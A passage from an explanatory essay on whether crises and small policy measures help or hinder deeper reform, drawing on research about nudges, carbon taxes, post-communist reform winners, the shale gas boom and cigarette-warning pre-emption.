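The learning also had limits. In 18 pairs the second event was more hazardous than the first, and in 11 of these it did more damage. People had often prepared for a repeat of the last disaster, and their levees and reservoirs were too small for a bigger one. Only two places suffered less from a more hazardous event. In Barcelona, flood damage fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, and along the Danube in Germany and Austria it fell from €4 billion in 2002 to €2.32 billion in 2013. Both had invested heavily in flood protection and reorganised their warning and emergency services.

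Economists have debated a similar claim, that governments adopt painful reforms only once economic conditions are bad enough. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found some support for it at the extremes. Countries performed better after very high inflation than after moderately high inflation, and the same was true of the gap between official and black-market exchange rates. A drift back towards the average would not explain this, since it would still leave the worst cases behind the moderate ones. But Easterly and Drazen found no such pattern for government deficits, foreign deficits or shrinking economies. They suggest that foreign aid may help explain the results. Better performance isn't the same as reform, though Fidrmuc and Mayes cite other research in which privatisation and more open trade also tended to follow high inflation.

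A broader study, *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021), found no such benefit. It covered 70 countries between 1973 and 2006, and compared how far governments freed up trade, banking and other sectors in the five years from the start of a banking, inflation or debt crisis with what happened at other times and in other countries. Crises made no significant difference in democracies, but autocratic governments reversed earlier reforms in several sectors. The researchers suggest that crises polarise voters in democracies and cause stalemate, while autocrats who fear losing power try to please established business interests. "Reform" in this study means moving towards freer markets, so a government that responded to a crisis with tighter controls on trade or lending would count as reversing reform, even if it thought it was addressing the cause.

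The way researchers identify a crisis may also hide part of its effect on reform. Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in a review also called *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, object to fixed thresholds, such as treating inflation above a certain rate as a crisis everywhere. They argue that the politics depends on how people perceive both the crisis and the burden of reform. Inflation of 20 percent may cause panic in one country and seem normal in another.

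In these studies, severe trouble sometimes precedes reform but doesn't reliably produce it. The clearest successes seem to have occurred where someone was able to act. The remedy for runaway inflation is well known, and a government and its central bank can mostly carry it out themselves, while Barcelona and the Danube countries had money to spend and agencies to reorganise. Without such capacity, more pressure may only lead to more short-term fixes, as in the factories that fell into the capability trap.

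### Withholding relief

Withholding a partial remedy to keep up pressure for a complete one would certainly harm people who are sick or flooded now, for an uncertain benefit that may go to others. The people harmed have seldom agreed to this, and those who make the decision seldom share the suffering. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end, which would make withholding relief as a tactic wrong even if it worked.

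People who judge actions only by their results could accept withholding relief to make a cure more likely, but only if the tactic were very effective. Suppose relief would prevent 60 units of harm a year for ten years, or 600 in total, and a cure would prevent 2,000. Withholding relief would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a cure by more than 30 percentage points. The evidence on disasters and financial crises gives little reason to expect such a large effect.

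There are better reasons for refusing some kinds of relief than using people's suffering to put pressure on others. Zhao and colleagues found that levees increase flooding along unprotected stretches of river, so a town that does without one may spare its neighbours some flooding. A government with a limited budget may also spend it on a cure rather than on relief because the cure will do more good.

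It is often possible to relieve a symptom without letting work on the cure depend on that symptom. The city in the model could hand out filters and also test its pipes, repairing 20 percent of all faults each year instead of 20 percent of those that residents notice. The hidden share h would then drop out of the equation, and the number of faulty pipes would settle at 25. In the successful firms that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers often reserved the time and money saved by early improvements for further ones. Such commitments still need a budget and political support, which may be harder to win once relief has made people more comfortable.

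## Whether people offered a small measure stop backing a large one

People may support a large measure less after a smaller one has eased the problem, or simply because the smaller one is on offer as an easier option. This is called crowding out. Researchers can test for it by offering the small measure to a randomly chosen group and checking whether that group supports the large measure less than others do.

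The best-known tests concern nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A common nudge is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. The economist George Loewenstein had long worried that governments would adopt nudges instead of stronger policies. In 2017 Richard Thaler, co-author of the book *Nudge*, remarked that the only reference given for this view was a newspaper column Loewenstein had co-written. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they could find no research for or against it. They ran six experiments of their own and published them in 2019.

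### Offering an alternative to a carbon tax

The large measure in most of the experiments was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The small one was a green-energy default, under which power companies would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment (1A), 201 people read about both policies online and then imagined they were policymakers. Half could either introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70.3 percent of them chose the tax. The other half could introduce the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55 percent of them chose the tax.

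The table shows support for the carbon tax across the experiments. In Experiments 1A, 1B and 2, only some people could choose the default. In the others, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

| Experiment | People compared | Tax alone, or tax first | Default also available, or default first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, brief description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
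| 1B, costs to households stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2, green-energy default | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 2, pension default | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| 3A, general public | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The falls in 1B and 4 are each small enough to be due to chance, but the average fall across the experiments is not. In Experiment 2, a default that enrolled workers in a pension plan did not affect support for the carbon tax, which rules out a simple dislike of adopting two policies at once. Support fell only when the default addressed the same problem as the tax. The effect did not run in reverse, since people who considered the tax first still supported the default. It also appeared outside climate policy. In 3A, considering a pension default first reduced support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, from 59 to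 41 percent.

Policy expertise did little to prevent crowding out. The 641 participants in 3B were graduates of Carnegie Mellon University's school of public policy, and more than half had held jobs that influenced policy. The effect also appeared among those who had held such jobs. The graduates rated the default as slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

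Such a mistake could explain much of the lost support. Suppose a voter wants emissions to fall by 20 units and believes that the tax and the default would each cut them by 15. The tax alone would provide 15 of those units, but if the default were in place, only 5 more would be needed, which may not seem worth a higher fuel bill. If the voter then learns that the default would cut emissions by only 1 unit, 19 are still needed, and all 15 from the tax count towards them.

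Experiment 4 tested this remedy. When Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein told people that the default would have only a small effect, support for the tax was 72 percent, about the same as when people considered the tax first. Support for the default hardly changed. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well. But mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because even people who rated the tax as more effective were less likely to choose it when the default was available. The researchers suspect that people welcome a reason to avoid a painful policy, and that stating the facts plainly removes that reason.

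The results of the experiments that made the default available to only some people have another possible explanation. Someone who prefers the default to the tax, and the tax to doing nothing, will choose the tax when the only alternative is doing nothing and drop it when the default becomes available. Their opinion of the tax has not changed. A government would still lose their vote for the tax, but arguing for the tax on its merits might not win it back.

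### Reminders of what people already do

A small measure can also be something people have done themselves. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) reports Seth Werfel's survey of people in Japan, where the government had urged households to save electricity after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident. Those who filled in a checklist of their own energy savings became less willing to support a higher carbon tax. Werfel attributes this to a sense that households had already made enough progress, and the effect was strongest among people who thought so. His respondents still knew about the problem, unlike the residents whose filters hid the faulty water pipes, but they thought that they and others were dealing with it.

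Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown found a similar effect in rural New Zealand (*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, 2022). Their 1,846 respondents owned lifestyle blocks, small rural properties whose owners often earn their living elsewhere. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, respondents who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste for the climate were less supportive of national climate policy, such as higher petrol and diesel prices. Support for biodiversity policy, such as pest control, was less affected. The loss of support was larger among people who worried more about climate change, so the effect may be strongest among the people a climate campaign most depends on. But the text told respondents that individual action was important, which may have led them to overrate it.

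Messages about personal behaviour may change what people do as well as which policies they prefer. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes research by Vlasceanu and colleagues in which such messages made people less likely to commit to voting or joining demonstrations. It also cites an estimate that one vote in a recent Canadian election could do more than 20 times as much for the climate as skipping a long flight. On that estimate, a campaign that persuaded 20 people to skip a long flight but led one of them not to vote would do more harm than good.

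*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) proposes that policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, compete for attention with broader ones, such as taxes and mandates. In two experiments with 1,800 people, some read about the first kind and others about the second. Those who read about individual policies proposed more of them, placed more responsibility on individuals, and were more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks wider reform. They may have repeated the examples fresh in their minds, although this explains the proposals better than the donations.

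### Studies that find no loss of support

Other researchers have looked for crowding out without finding it. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students, and a second with 624 other Australians. In the first, people rated ten climate policies, of which two, five or eight were aimed at individuals. In the second, they rated eight policies of a single type or took a science quiz. These differences had no significant effect on support for government policy, the perceived need for deeper change in society, or how far people held the government responsible.

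These experiments are weaker evidence against crowding out than they appear. The first had about 100 people per group in each country, so by a standard calculation it would miss an effect as large as the average in the six nudge experiments about 40% of the time. The second was large enough to detect such an effect most of the time. But neither asked people to choose between a small policy and a large one aimed at the same problem, which is where the earlier studies found the clearest loss. In the second experiment, Australians who said they came across more individual measures in daily life were also somewhat less supportive of climate policy, which is consistent with crowding out. But they were less likely to think that individual measures could replace government action, which is hard to reconcile with it.

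How people think about their own efforts also seems to affect whether they support larger measures. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that reflecting on sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy's costs fell on individuals rather than industry. Ghasemi and colleagues recount that this loss disappeared, and even reversed, when people considered how their past actions fitted their values. People may be more willing to go on when they see those actions as a sign that they care about the issue, rather than as proof that they have done their share.

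Psychologists call the effect of one behaviour on another spillover. It is positive if the first behaviour makes the second more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely. Two meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give average effects in standard deviations. If half the public supports a policy, an effect of −0.01 lowers support by about half a percentage point, and a fall of 0.30, the average in the nudge experiments, lowers it by about 15 points.

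| | Spillover to intentions | Spillover to behaviour | Spillover to policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maki and colleagues, 22 studies | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Geiger and colleagues, 38 studies | 0.15 | 0.01 | Not measured |

Getting people to do one green thing has almost no average effect on what else they do or support, though it makes them slightly more inclined to say they will do more, judging by the figures from Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, and Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*. An average near zero can hide gains in some settings and losses in others. Both teams found that spillover was more likely to be positive when interventions appealed to people's own motives, and Geiger and colleagues found less of it when money was involved.

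Another difference is that the meta-analyses measured spillover from something a person does, whereas the nudge experiments gave people a second policy to choose. This may explain an apparent conflict over whether similarity helps. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) advises campaigners to promote behaviours that resemble the policies they want, because people who do one thing tend to do similar things. In the nudge experiments, however, the default lowered support only for a tax aimed at the same problem. Similarity may increase support when people see two actions as expressions of the same commitment, but reduce it when they see two policies as alternative solutions to the same problem.

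### Carbon removal and the worry about moral hazard

There is a similar dispute about technologies that would remove carbon dioxide from the air or cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Critics fear that the prospect of these technologies will make people less willing to cut emissions. They call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people covered against a loss may take less care to avoid it.

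Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) found some support for the fear in a survey of 984 Americans, described in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*. Reading about certain forms of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported emission cuts less. But this indirect effect depends on the assumption that the lower sense of threat caused the lower support. A later study by Raimi and colleagues found no loss of support, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

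For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether those people went on to support a large American environmental charity. Messages about carbon removal or reflecting sunlight generally drew no more or less support than ordinary climate messages. The exceptions involved extreme messengers or wording. This test of behaviour is more realistic than a survey, but supporting a charity costs less than paying a carbon tax.

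Some evidence points in the opposite direction. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* describes British focus groups, held in 2009, in which several people said they would do more to cut their own emissions if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering. Apparently they took the investment as a sign that the problem was serious. In a laboratory game, groups that could use solar geoengineering also invested more in cutting emissions than groups that could not. In *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, Sloot and Bostrom (2024) judge the evidence on carbon removal to be mixed.

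Even if voters don't change their views, governments and companies may count on future carbon removal when they set their targets. In a survey of experts by the Institute for Policy Integrity, nearly 48 percent thought the world would cut emissions significantly more if large-scale removal did not become viable by 2075. The institute notes that this could reflect either moral hazard or a sensible choice, since removing some carbon may cost less than avoiding the most expensive emissions. The answers are predictions, so they don't show that any government has delayed a cut.

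Campaigners often respond that the world must do both. Markusson, in *Beyond 'doing both'*, considers this empty unless they also explain how small a part removal can play compared with emission cuts. The fourth nudge experiment supports that advice, because the statement about the default's small effect is what restored support for the tax.

### When a visible carbon price changes motivation

A large measure might in turn displace private effort. People who drive less out of concern for the climate may stop bothering once they pay a carbon price, because they feel either that the government has taken over responsibility or that they have paid for the damage.

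Eßer (2026), in *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*, examined this with about 2,600 people in Germany, which has priced carbon from transport and heating since 2021. Participants chose repeatedly between a train trip and a car trip as the price of fuel rose. Some saw only the total prices, while others also saw how much of the fuel price came from the carbon price. On average, seeing the carbon price reduced demand for fuel beyond the effect of the price itself. In certain subgroups it increased demand, which Eßer links to misunderstandings of how carbon pricing works. Explaining the policy reduced this effect. Seeing the carbon price also raised support for the policy, by up to 8 percentage points when people also received an explanation.

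British shoppers reacted differently in an experiment by Pizzo, Gravert and colleagues (2024), *Carbon Taxes Crowd Out Climate Concern*. The researchers gave 3,006 people £20 each to choose between pairs of products, such as dairy and plant-based ice cream, and delivered the chosen goods to 30 of them. One group saw a carbon tax on the more polluting product, and another saw an import tax of the same size. When the label showed a tax of zero, the carbon tax group chose the more polluting product 76 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the import tax group. At a tax of 20 percent, the carbon tax group chose it more often than the import tax group, 64 percent of the time compared with 61 percent. People who were worried about the climate accounted for this reversal.

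The carbon tax still cut purchases of the polluting goods, though by less than the import tax did. The shoppers' reaction may not have been a mistake. Pizzo and colleagues used the carbon tax revenue to buy and retire European emission permits, and they had told shoppers so. Paying the tax therefore did something for the climate, whereas Eßer stressed in the explanation that a carbon tax does not offset emissions. How a government uses the revenue may influence whether a carbon price replaces people's own efforts or reinforces them.

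### From a survey answer to a policy in force

Nobody in the nudge experiments had to pay the tax they chose. Hypothetical choices could exaggerate crowding out, because people may give less thought to a policy that will never affect them. They could also hide some of it, because people may support a painful tax more readily when they won't have to pay it. The researchers also measured support within minutes of describing the default. In politics, years may pass between a small measure and a vote on a larger one, which gives people time to forget the small measure, become disappointed with it or see its value.

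A survey that followed 2,778 Australians from 2021 to 2024 comes closer to this timescale. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* found that people who did more for the climate in their own lives also supported stronger policy and took part in more collective action. Because that comparison mostly reflects the values people already hold, the researchers also tested whether people who did more than usual for the climate in one year became more or less supportive the next. They found little sign of either. Support for climate policy fell slightly over the period, but Lyne (2026) reports in *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either* that personal habits stayed fairly stable, so they are unlikely to have caused the fall. Stable habits also weaken the test, because it depends on people changing what they do.

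The Australian survey followed private habits. A government programme may have other effects, because ministers can cite it and some citizens gain a stake in it. The Chinese city of Quzhou rewarded households for recycling. *The crowding out effect of financial incentives* (Ling, Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that the rewards weakened people's willingness to follow environmental social norms. *Incentivizing household recycling crowds out public support for other waste management policies* (2021), a long-term study, found that incentives of this kind also lowered support for other waste policies. Neither study assigned the incentives at random. In Switzerland, however, people who said that earlier climate policies had influenced them were more willing to accept higher taxes. Too few studies follow real programmes to show which result is typical.

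How much a loss of support matters also depends on the initial level of support. The fall from 70 to 55 percent in the first nudge experiment would leave a majority for the tax, while the fall from 61 to 43 percent in experiment 3A would defeat it in a referendum. The average spillover effect, half a percentage point, would change the result of only the closest votes.

### Individuals or the system

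In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) argue more broadly that interventions to help individuals choose better have achieved little and have drawn attention and support away from changes to the system. These interventions belong to the i-frame, which treats social problems as the result of individual weaknesses such as poor self-control, while the s-frame looks to the system of rules and incentives in which people choose. Chater and Loewenstein had long worked in the i-frame themselves and came to think this was a mistake. They also argue that companies exploit the i-frame. *The Clever Corporate Sleight of Hand That Keeps Individuals Guilty*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of their later book, gives the example of the fossil fuel industry, which urges people to go on a "low-carbon diet" while lobbying against regulation.

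Their paper drew 33 published commentaries. A common reply is that the two frames overlap. A green-energy default, for example, changes what individuals buy, but a government has to impose it on power companies. Ghasemi and colleagues add that strict policies need public trust and cooperation, and that visible changes in how people live can show politicians that voters would accept more. They also warn that presenting the frames as rivals could teach people to trade one off against the other. But they accept that many nudges have modest effects and that exaggerating those effects could crowd out support for stronger policies.

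The distinction between the frames is also different from the distinction between shallow and deep changes. A carbon tax is the standard example of an s-frame policy, but its rate is a parameter, so changing it is a shallow change. Most of the experiments therefore compare a mild measure with a stricter one and provide little evidence about whether people would support changing a system's rules or goals.

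The evidence on public opinion supports a narrower claim than Chater and Loewenstein's. People are most likely to stop supporting a costly policy when someone offers them an easier one for the same problem and lets them believe it will be enough. Ordinary green habits seem to do little to weaken support. But the argument about companies doesn't depend on voters changing their minds, because an industry can delay a law, even one that most of the public wants, by persuading ministers to run an awareness campaign instead.

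## How a halfway measure creates its own defenders

An industry that wants reform to stop at a mild measure usually has money at stake, and some of that money may come from the measure itself. A mild measure can block deeper reform by creating winners who earn more if reform goes no further, or by attracting investment that makes the halfway state costly to leave. This kind of absorption can happen even when everyone still sees the problem and most voters still want it solved.

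### The winners of partial reform

When communist governments fell in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, many scholars expected the losers from market reform to stop it. They thought freeing prices and closing inefficient factories would bring inflation and unemployment before it brought growth, so voters would throw the reformers out. The usual advice was to shield reforming governments from voters until the benefits arrived.

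Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the most common obstruction to post-communist reform came from people who had already gained from it. Managers who had become owners stripped their firms' assets and resisted rules that would have let shareholders stop them. Bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed efforts to reduce inflation, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions. These people wanted reform to stop where it was, though they had not opposed its start and did not want communism back.

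Oil exports show why. Several governments freed foreign trade while still controlling prices at home. If a manager could buy a million barrels at a controlled price of $3 and sell them abroad for $15, the gap was worth $12 million. Freeing the home price, the obvious next step, would wipe that out. Economists call such income a rent, because it comes from a privileged position and not from producing anything more. In Hellman's account, winners oppose the next step as long as

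their share of the economy's gain < the rent they would lose

If completing the reform would add $100 million to national income and the manager could expect 2 percent of it, he would give up $12 million from the price gap to get $2 million. But if ten exporters shared the same trade, each would earn only $1.2 million from the gap, and all ten would do better with the reform completed.

Dewatripont and Roland argued that a country has a motive to finish a reform whose parts work badly on their own. The oil example shows a weakness in that argument, since a half-finished reform can work badly for a country but very well for the few people who can block the rest of it.

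To test the idea, Hellman divided the post-communist countries unaffected by war into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business, then compared the groups. He measured how partial each country's reforms were by the variance of its ratings from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which scored nine areas, such as privatisation, banking and competition policy, from 1 to 4. Variance measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. Ratings of 4, 4, 1 and 1, for example, have a variance of 2.25. The measure is rough, because a country rated 2 in every area has a variance of zero, although its reforms are far from complete.

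| Group | Progress across the nine areas | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in output, 1989 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | Fairly even | 18 percent | 19 percent |
| High intermediate | Uneven | 43 percent | 35 percent |
| Low intermediate | Uneven | 53 percent | 43 percent |
| Slow reformers | Fairly even | 30 percent | 28 percent |

The countries in the middle did worst on both counts. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. In Russia it doubled, and the richest fifth's share of national income rose by 20 percentage points.

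Voters removed reforming governments in six of the eleven countries in the top two groups, but this rarely undid the reforms. Between 1989 and 1994, the World Bank's liberalisation scores show only two reversals in the whole region, both slight, in Bulgaria and Slovakia. Countries with stronger political rights had reformed further, with a correlation of 0.78. Hellman concluded that reformers should restrain the winners, and that the best way to do so was to give the losers a say.

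### Later tests

Partial reform, inequality and economic decline went together in these figures, but that doesn't show that winners caused the delay, and Hellman made no causal claim from the figures. Nobody had measured the winners' power, so he used political rights and the size of governing coalitions as substitutes.

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, compared the two theories in 25 countries up to 1999, controlling for war, earlier income and trade with the European Union. The study measured successful reform by low inflation and economic growth. For an otherwise typical country, the model predicted inflation of about 55 percent under democracy and more than 110 percent under authoritarian rule. It predicted that output per person would be about 24 percent below its 1987 level under democracy and 32 percent below under authoritarian rule. High unemployment,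 which should have strengthened opposition to reform, was associated with lower inflation and a smaller fall in output. But unemployment may partly have reflected governments closing inefficient firms, so this result is weaker evidence against the older theory than it looks.

Hellman's theory implies that long-serving governments should reform less, because winners have had time to entrench themselves. But Slantchev found that longer tenure made little difference in democracies and was associated with better results under authoritarian rule. Slantchev also considered the winners' influence nearly impossible to measure, since much of it works through personal contacts. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that losers were the main obstacle to reform, but only indirect evidence that winners were.

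Gehlbach and Malesky (2010), in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, added a formal model and further evidence from the region. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Gehlbach and Malesky showed that additional veto players can help reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient version of it. Additional veto players also make a completed reform harder to reverse. But they would normally make reform harder to achieve, and Pahle and colleagues advise climate reformers to avoid decisions that opponents can veto.

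*After the Big Bang* (2004) presents a theoretical model of whether owners of newly privatised firms will support courts and secure property rights once they have something to protect. In the model, their support depends on what they expect other owners to do. If enough owners prefer to strip assets, the rule of law becomes less likely, investing becomes riskier, and stripping assets becomes the sensible choice for others too. Even owners who would prefer a country with reliable courts may therefore help to prevent one.

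A more basic objection is that elites may have wanted the halfway state from the start. The Cato Institute, a pro-market think tank, found that most countries that took an early lead in market reform were still ahead 25 years later. It suggests that elites who freed markets quickly were also committed to building good institutions, while those who favoured gradual reform often wanted to extract as much wealth as they could. In that case the same people chose the first step and blocked the second, and a different first step might not have changed the outcome. Both explanations can be true, because a measure designed to enrich a few people also gives them more money to defend it.

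### Cheap gas and clean research

A halfway measure can also delay the next step even when no one lobbies to keep it. Between 2007 and 2018, new drilling methods raised American natural gas production by half, and gas replaced much of the coal in power stations. Many people saw gas as a bridge to clean energy because burning it releases less than half as much carbon dioxide as coal per unit of electricity.

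Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, built a model of what such a boom does to research. Electricity comes from coal, gas or clean sources, and customers can partly replace one with another. A fixed number of researchers work on either fossil fuel plants or clean technology, wherever they expect to earn more. Crowding reduces their progress, so four times as many researchers in a field advance it only twice as fast. Without subsidies, these assumptions give

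clean researchers / fossil researchers = (clean revenue / fossil revenue)²

where revenue means what the power plants earn after paying for fuel. If the revenues are equal, half the researchers work on clean technology. Cheap gas wins customers for fossil fuel plants and leaves the plants more of what those customers pay. If it raises the plants' revenue by 25 percent, the right-hand side falls to 0.8², or 0.64, and the clean share of researchers drops to 39 percent. Fossil fuel plants then improve faster, which tends to raise their revenue and attract still more researchers.

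The boom can either delay clean energy or prevent it, depending on how advanced clean technology is when the boom arrives. If clean technology is far enough ahead, it still wins, but later than it would have. If it is far behind, it loses with or without the boom. Acemoglu and colleagues call the case in between a fossil-fuel trap, where clean energy loses only because of the boom.

They fitted the model to the American electricity industry and represented the boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction. In the short run, emissions per unit of electricity fall by 11.5 percent and electricity use rises by 8 percent, so total emissions fall by about 4.5 percent. From about 2023, however, emissions are higher than they would have been without the boom, and the difference reaches 30 to 35 percent by 2100. Under the policies of 2006 to 2020, the industry falls into the trap. It escapes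 if the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 are permanent, but Congress cut back the support for wind and solar power in 2025.

The remedy in the model is a large subsidy for clean research together with a carbon tax. The best subsidy is about 70 percent even without cheap gas, and about 25 percentage points higher in the early decades of a gas boom, while the best carbon tax hardly changes. With both policies in place, the boom makes people better off, because they get the early fall in emissions without losing the research. Under the policies of 2006 to 2020, it makes them worse off by the equivalent of 1.5 percent of consumption every year. Most of that loss comes from counting climate damage abroad, and for Americans alone the boom is close to neutral.

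### What the patents show

American inventors filed 2,955 patent applications for clean energy in 2009 and 860 in 2016. The ratio of clean to fossil fuel patents fell from 1.47 in 2006–2010 to 1.02 in 2011–2015. The model gave similar ratios, 1.52 and 1.08, although Acemoglu and colleagues had not adjusted it to match the observed ones.

Gas prices probably explain only part of this. Across 32 countries, when gas prices were 1 percent higher, the ratio of clean to fossil fuel patents was about 0.25 percent higher two years later. At that rate, halving the price would lower the ratio by about 16 percent, roughly half of the American fall. The estimate leaves out any response to gas prices that all countries shared, so the true effect could be larger. But clean patenting also declined in France and Germany, which produce no shale gas, and in China. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that inventors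 may have used up the easier ideas and that cheap Chinese solar panels may have discouraged rivals, although wind patents also fell.

*Does the shale gas revolution hinder clean energy innovation?* (2026) supports the main finding with patent data up to 2018. It estimates that the boom lowered the ratio of clean to fossil fuel electricity patents by 1.60. In the other study, the American ratio was below 1.60 even before the boom, so the two studies probably count patents differently or make different assumptions about what would have happened without the boom. Both find that the boom lowered the ratio, but they disagree on how much.

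The long-run forecast is less certain than the fall in patents. In the model, clean technology improves only through research, but solar panels and batteries have also become cheaper as factories made more of them. Gas plants can start and stop quickly, which helps a grid that depends on wind and sun. When Acemoglu and colleagues added this advantage to the model, the gas boom cut emissions more at first but still reduced clean research under reasonable assumptions.

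### Plants that are already built

The model does not cover the other kind of lock-in, which comes from money already spent on plants and pipelines. For example, suppose a town needs a new power station when gas power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $25 pays for the plant and $35 for fuel and other running costs. Clean power costs $70, so the town builds the gas plant. Ten years later, clean power costs $50. A town without a plant would now choose clean power, but this one has already spent the $25 and would save only the $35 by shutting its plant down. It will keep burning gas until clean power costs less than $35 or a carbon price adds more than $15 to the cost of gas. At the emission rate Acemoglu and colleagues use, 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour, adding $15 takes a carbon price of about $35 a tonne. A year before the plant opened, $25 a tonne would have made clean power cheaper.

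The plant may still have been worth building. Coal emits about 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 30 years of gas power produces as much as 13 years of coal power. Gas therefore reduces the town's total emissions if the town would otherwise have burned coal for another 20 years, but increases them if it would have switched from coal to clean power after ten. The effect depends heavily on how long the plant runs, and a permit that expires after ten years could keep most of the early benefit. The owner will have good reason to ask for an extension, and the plant's workers may support the request.

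### When a weak rule becomes a ceiling

A weak rule can also legally block stronger ones. In federal countries such as the United States, a national law may override state and local laws on the same subject (pre-emption). Some national laws set a minimum standard that states may exceed, while others prevent states from adopting stricter rules.

Cigarette warnings are an example of a ceiling. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, issued a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress replaced the rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The new warning appeared only on packs and said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Under the Act, no other health statement could be required on packs, and no warning could be required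 in advertisements until July 1969.

Congress then passed a second law, which strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. But it also barred states from restricting other cigarette advertising on health grounds. Thirty years later, Massachusetts tried to ban outdoor tobacco advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law overrode the ban for cigarettes. States could not limit where and when companies advertised cigarettes until Congress changed the law in 2009.

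The companies had good reason to defend this arrangement. It saved them the cost of complying with different rules in different states, and it protected them in court. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that smokers could not sue under state law by claiming that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, though they could still sue for fraud.

The ceiling applied only to labels and advertising. States remained free to tax cigarettes and ban smoking in public places, and many did both. It's uncertain how many states would have passed strict advertising rules in the 1970s if Congress had let them, though Massachusetts did adopt a stricter rule and lose it.

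The wording of a warning label is a minor detail, but the power to change it is part of the system's design. The Montreal Protocol set weak limits but included a good procedure for tightening them, whereas the cigarette laws required a weak warning and prohibited going further. Anyone judging a weak rule, including in the current American disputes over state AI laws, therefore needs to check whether it allows or blocks stricter rules later.

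### Who earns more if the next step is taken?

Early measures can also create winners who want further reform, as when California's renewable energy companies helped defend its climate law. These companies and the post-communist oil exporters both owed part of their income to an early reform, but stricter climate policy would bring the companies more business, while further market reform would cost the exporters their rent. So when assessing any measure, it helps to ask who would earn more from the next step.

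Whether supporters of a halfway measure will back the next step depends on what that step is. A carbon price of $20 a tonne adds about $20 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and less than $9 to one from gas, so a gas producer competing mainly with coal may welcome it. A rule requiring carbon-free electricity would eliminate the same producer's market. Its support for the carbon price is no evidence that it will support the rule, and the profits it earns in the meantime will help it fight the rule.

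People who stand to gain from a change don't always support it. Europe's renewable energy companies, for example, long distrusted emissions trading. The winners' power matters as well as their number, since a few exporters with access to ministers can have more influence than millions of people who would each gain a little.

If the main winners from the first step would lose from the next one, a government can change the first step before their income depends on it. It can auction a privilege instead of giving it away, let more firms compete for it, or set an end date. It can also help the winners profit from what comes next, as CFC makers did from substitutes. A gas company that has invested in wind farms would lose less from a rule against burning gas.

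## Choosing between a small step first and a deep change at once

A government can skip a halfway measure and try for the deep change directly, instead of redesigning the measure. The better choice depends mainly on whether the small step would make the deep change more likely, and on how long reformers can wait. Writers on social change have defended both approaches, and some have looked for small steps that strengthen the people who want deeper change.

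### Small wins first

*Small Wins* (1984), by the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, is the best-known defence of starting small. Weick defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Such a win can still be a deep change. In 1972, for example, after a campaign by gay activists, the Library of Congress stopped filing books on their movement under abnormal sexual relations, which changed a rule about how libraries describe people.

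Part of Weick's argument is psychological. Strong emotion helps people with tasks they have practised, but on difficult and unfamiliar tasks it makes them notice less and fall back on old habits. Telling people a problem is enormous can therefore make them worse at solving it, unless they already know what to do. The rest of the argument is political. A small win attracts allies and money, and it often brings the next solvable problem into view. Opponents may overlook it or accept a small loss without resisting.

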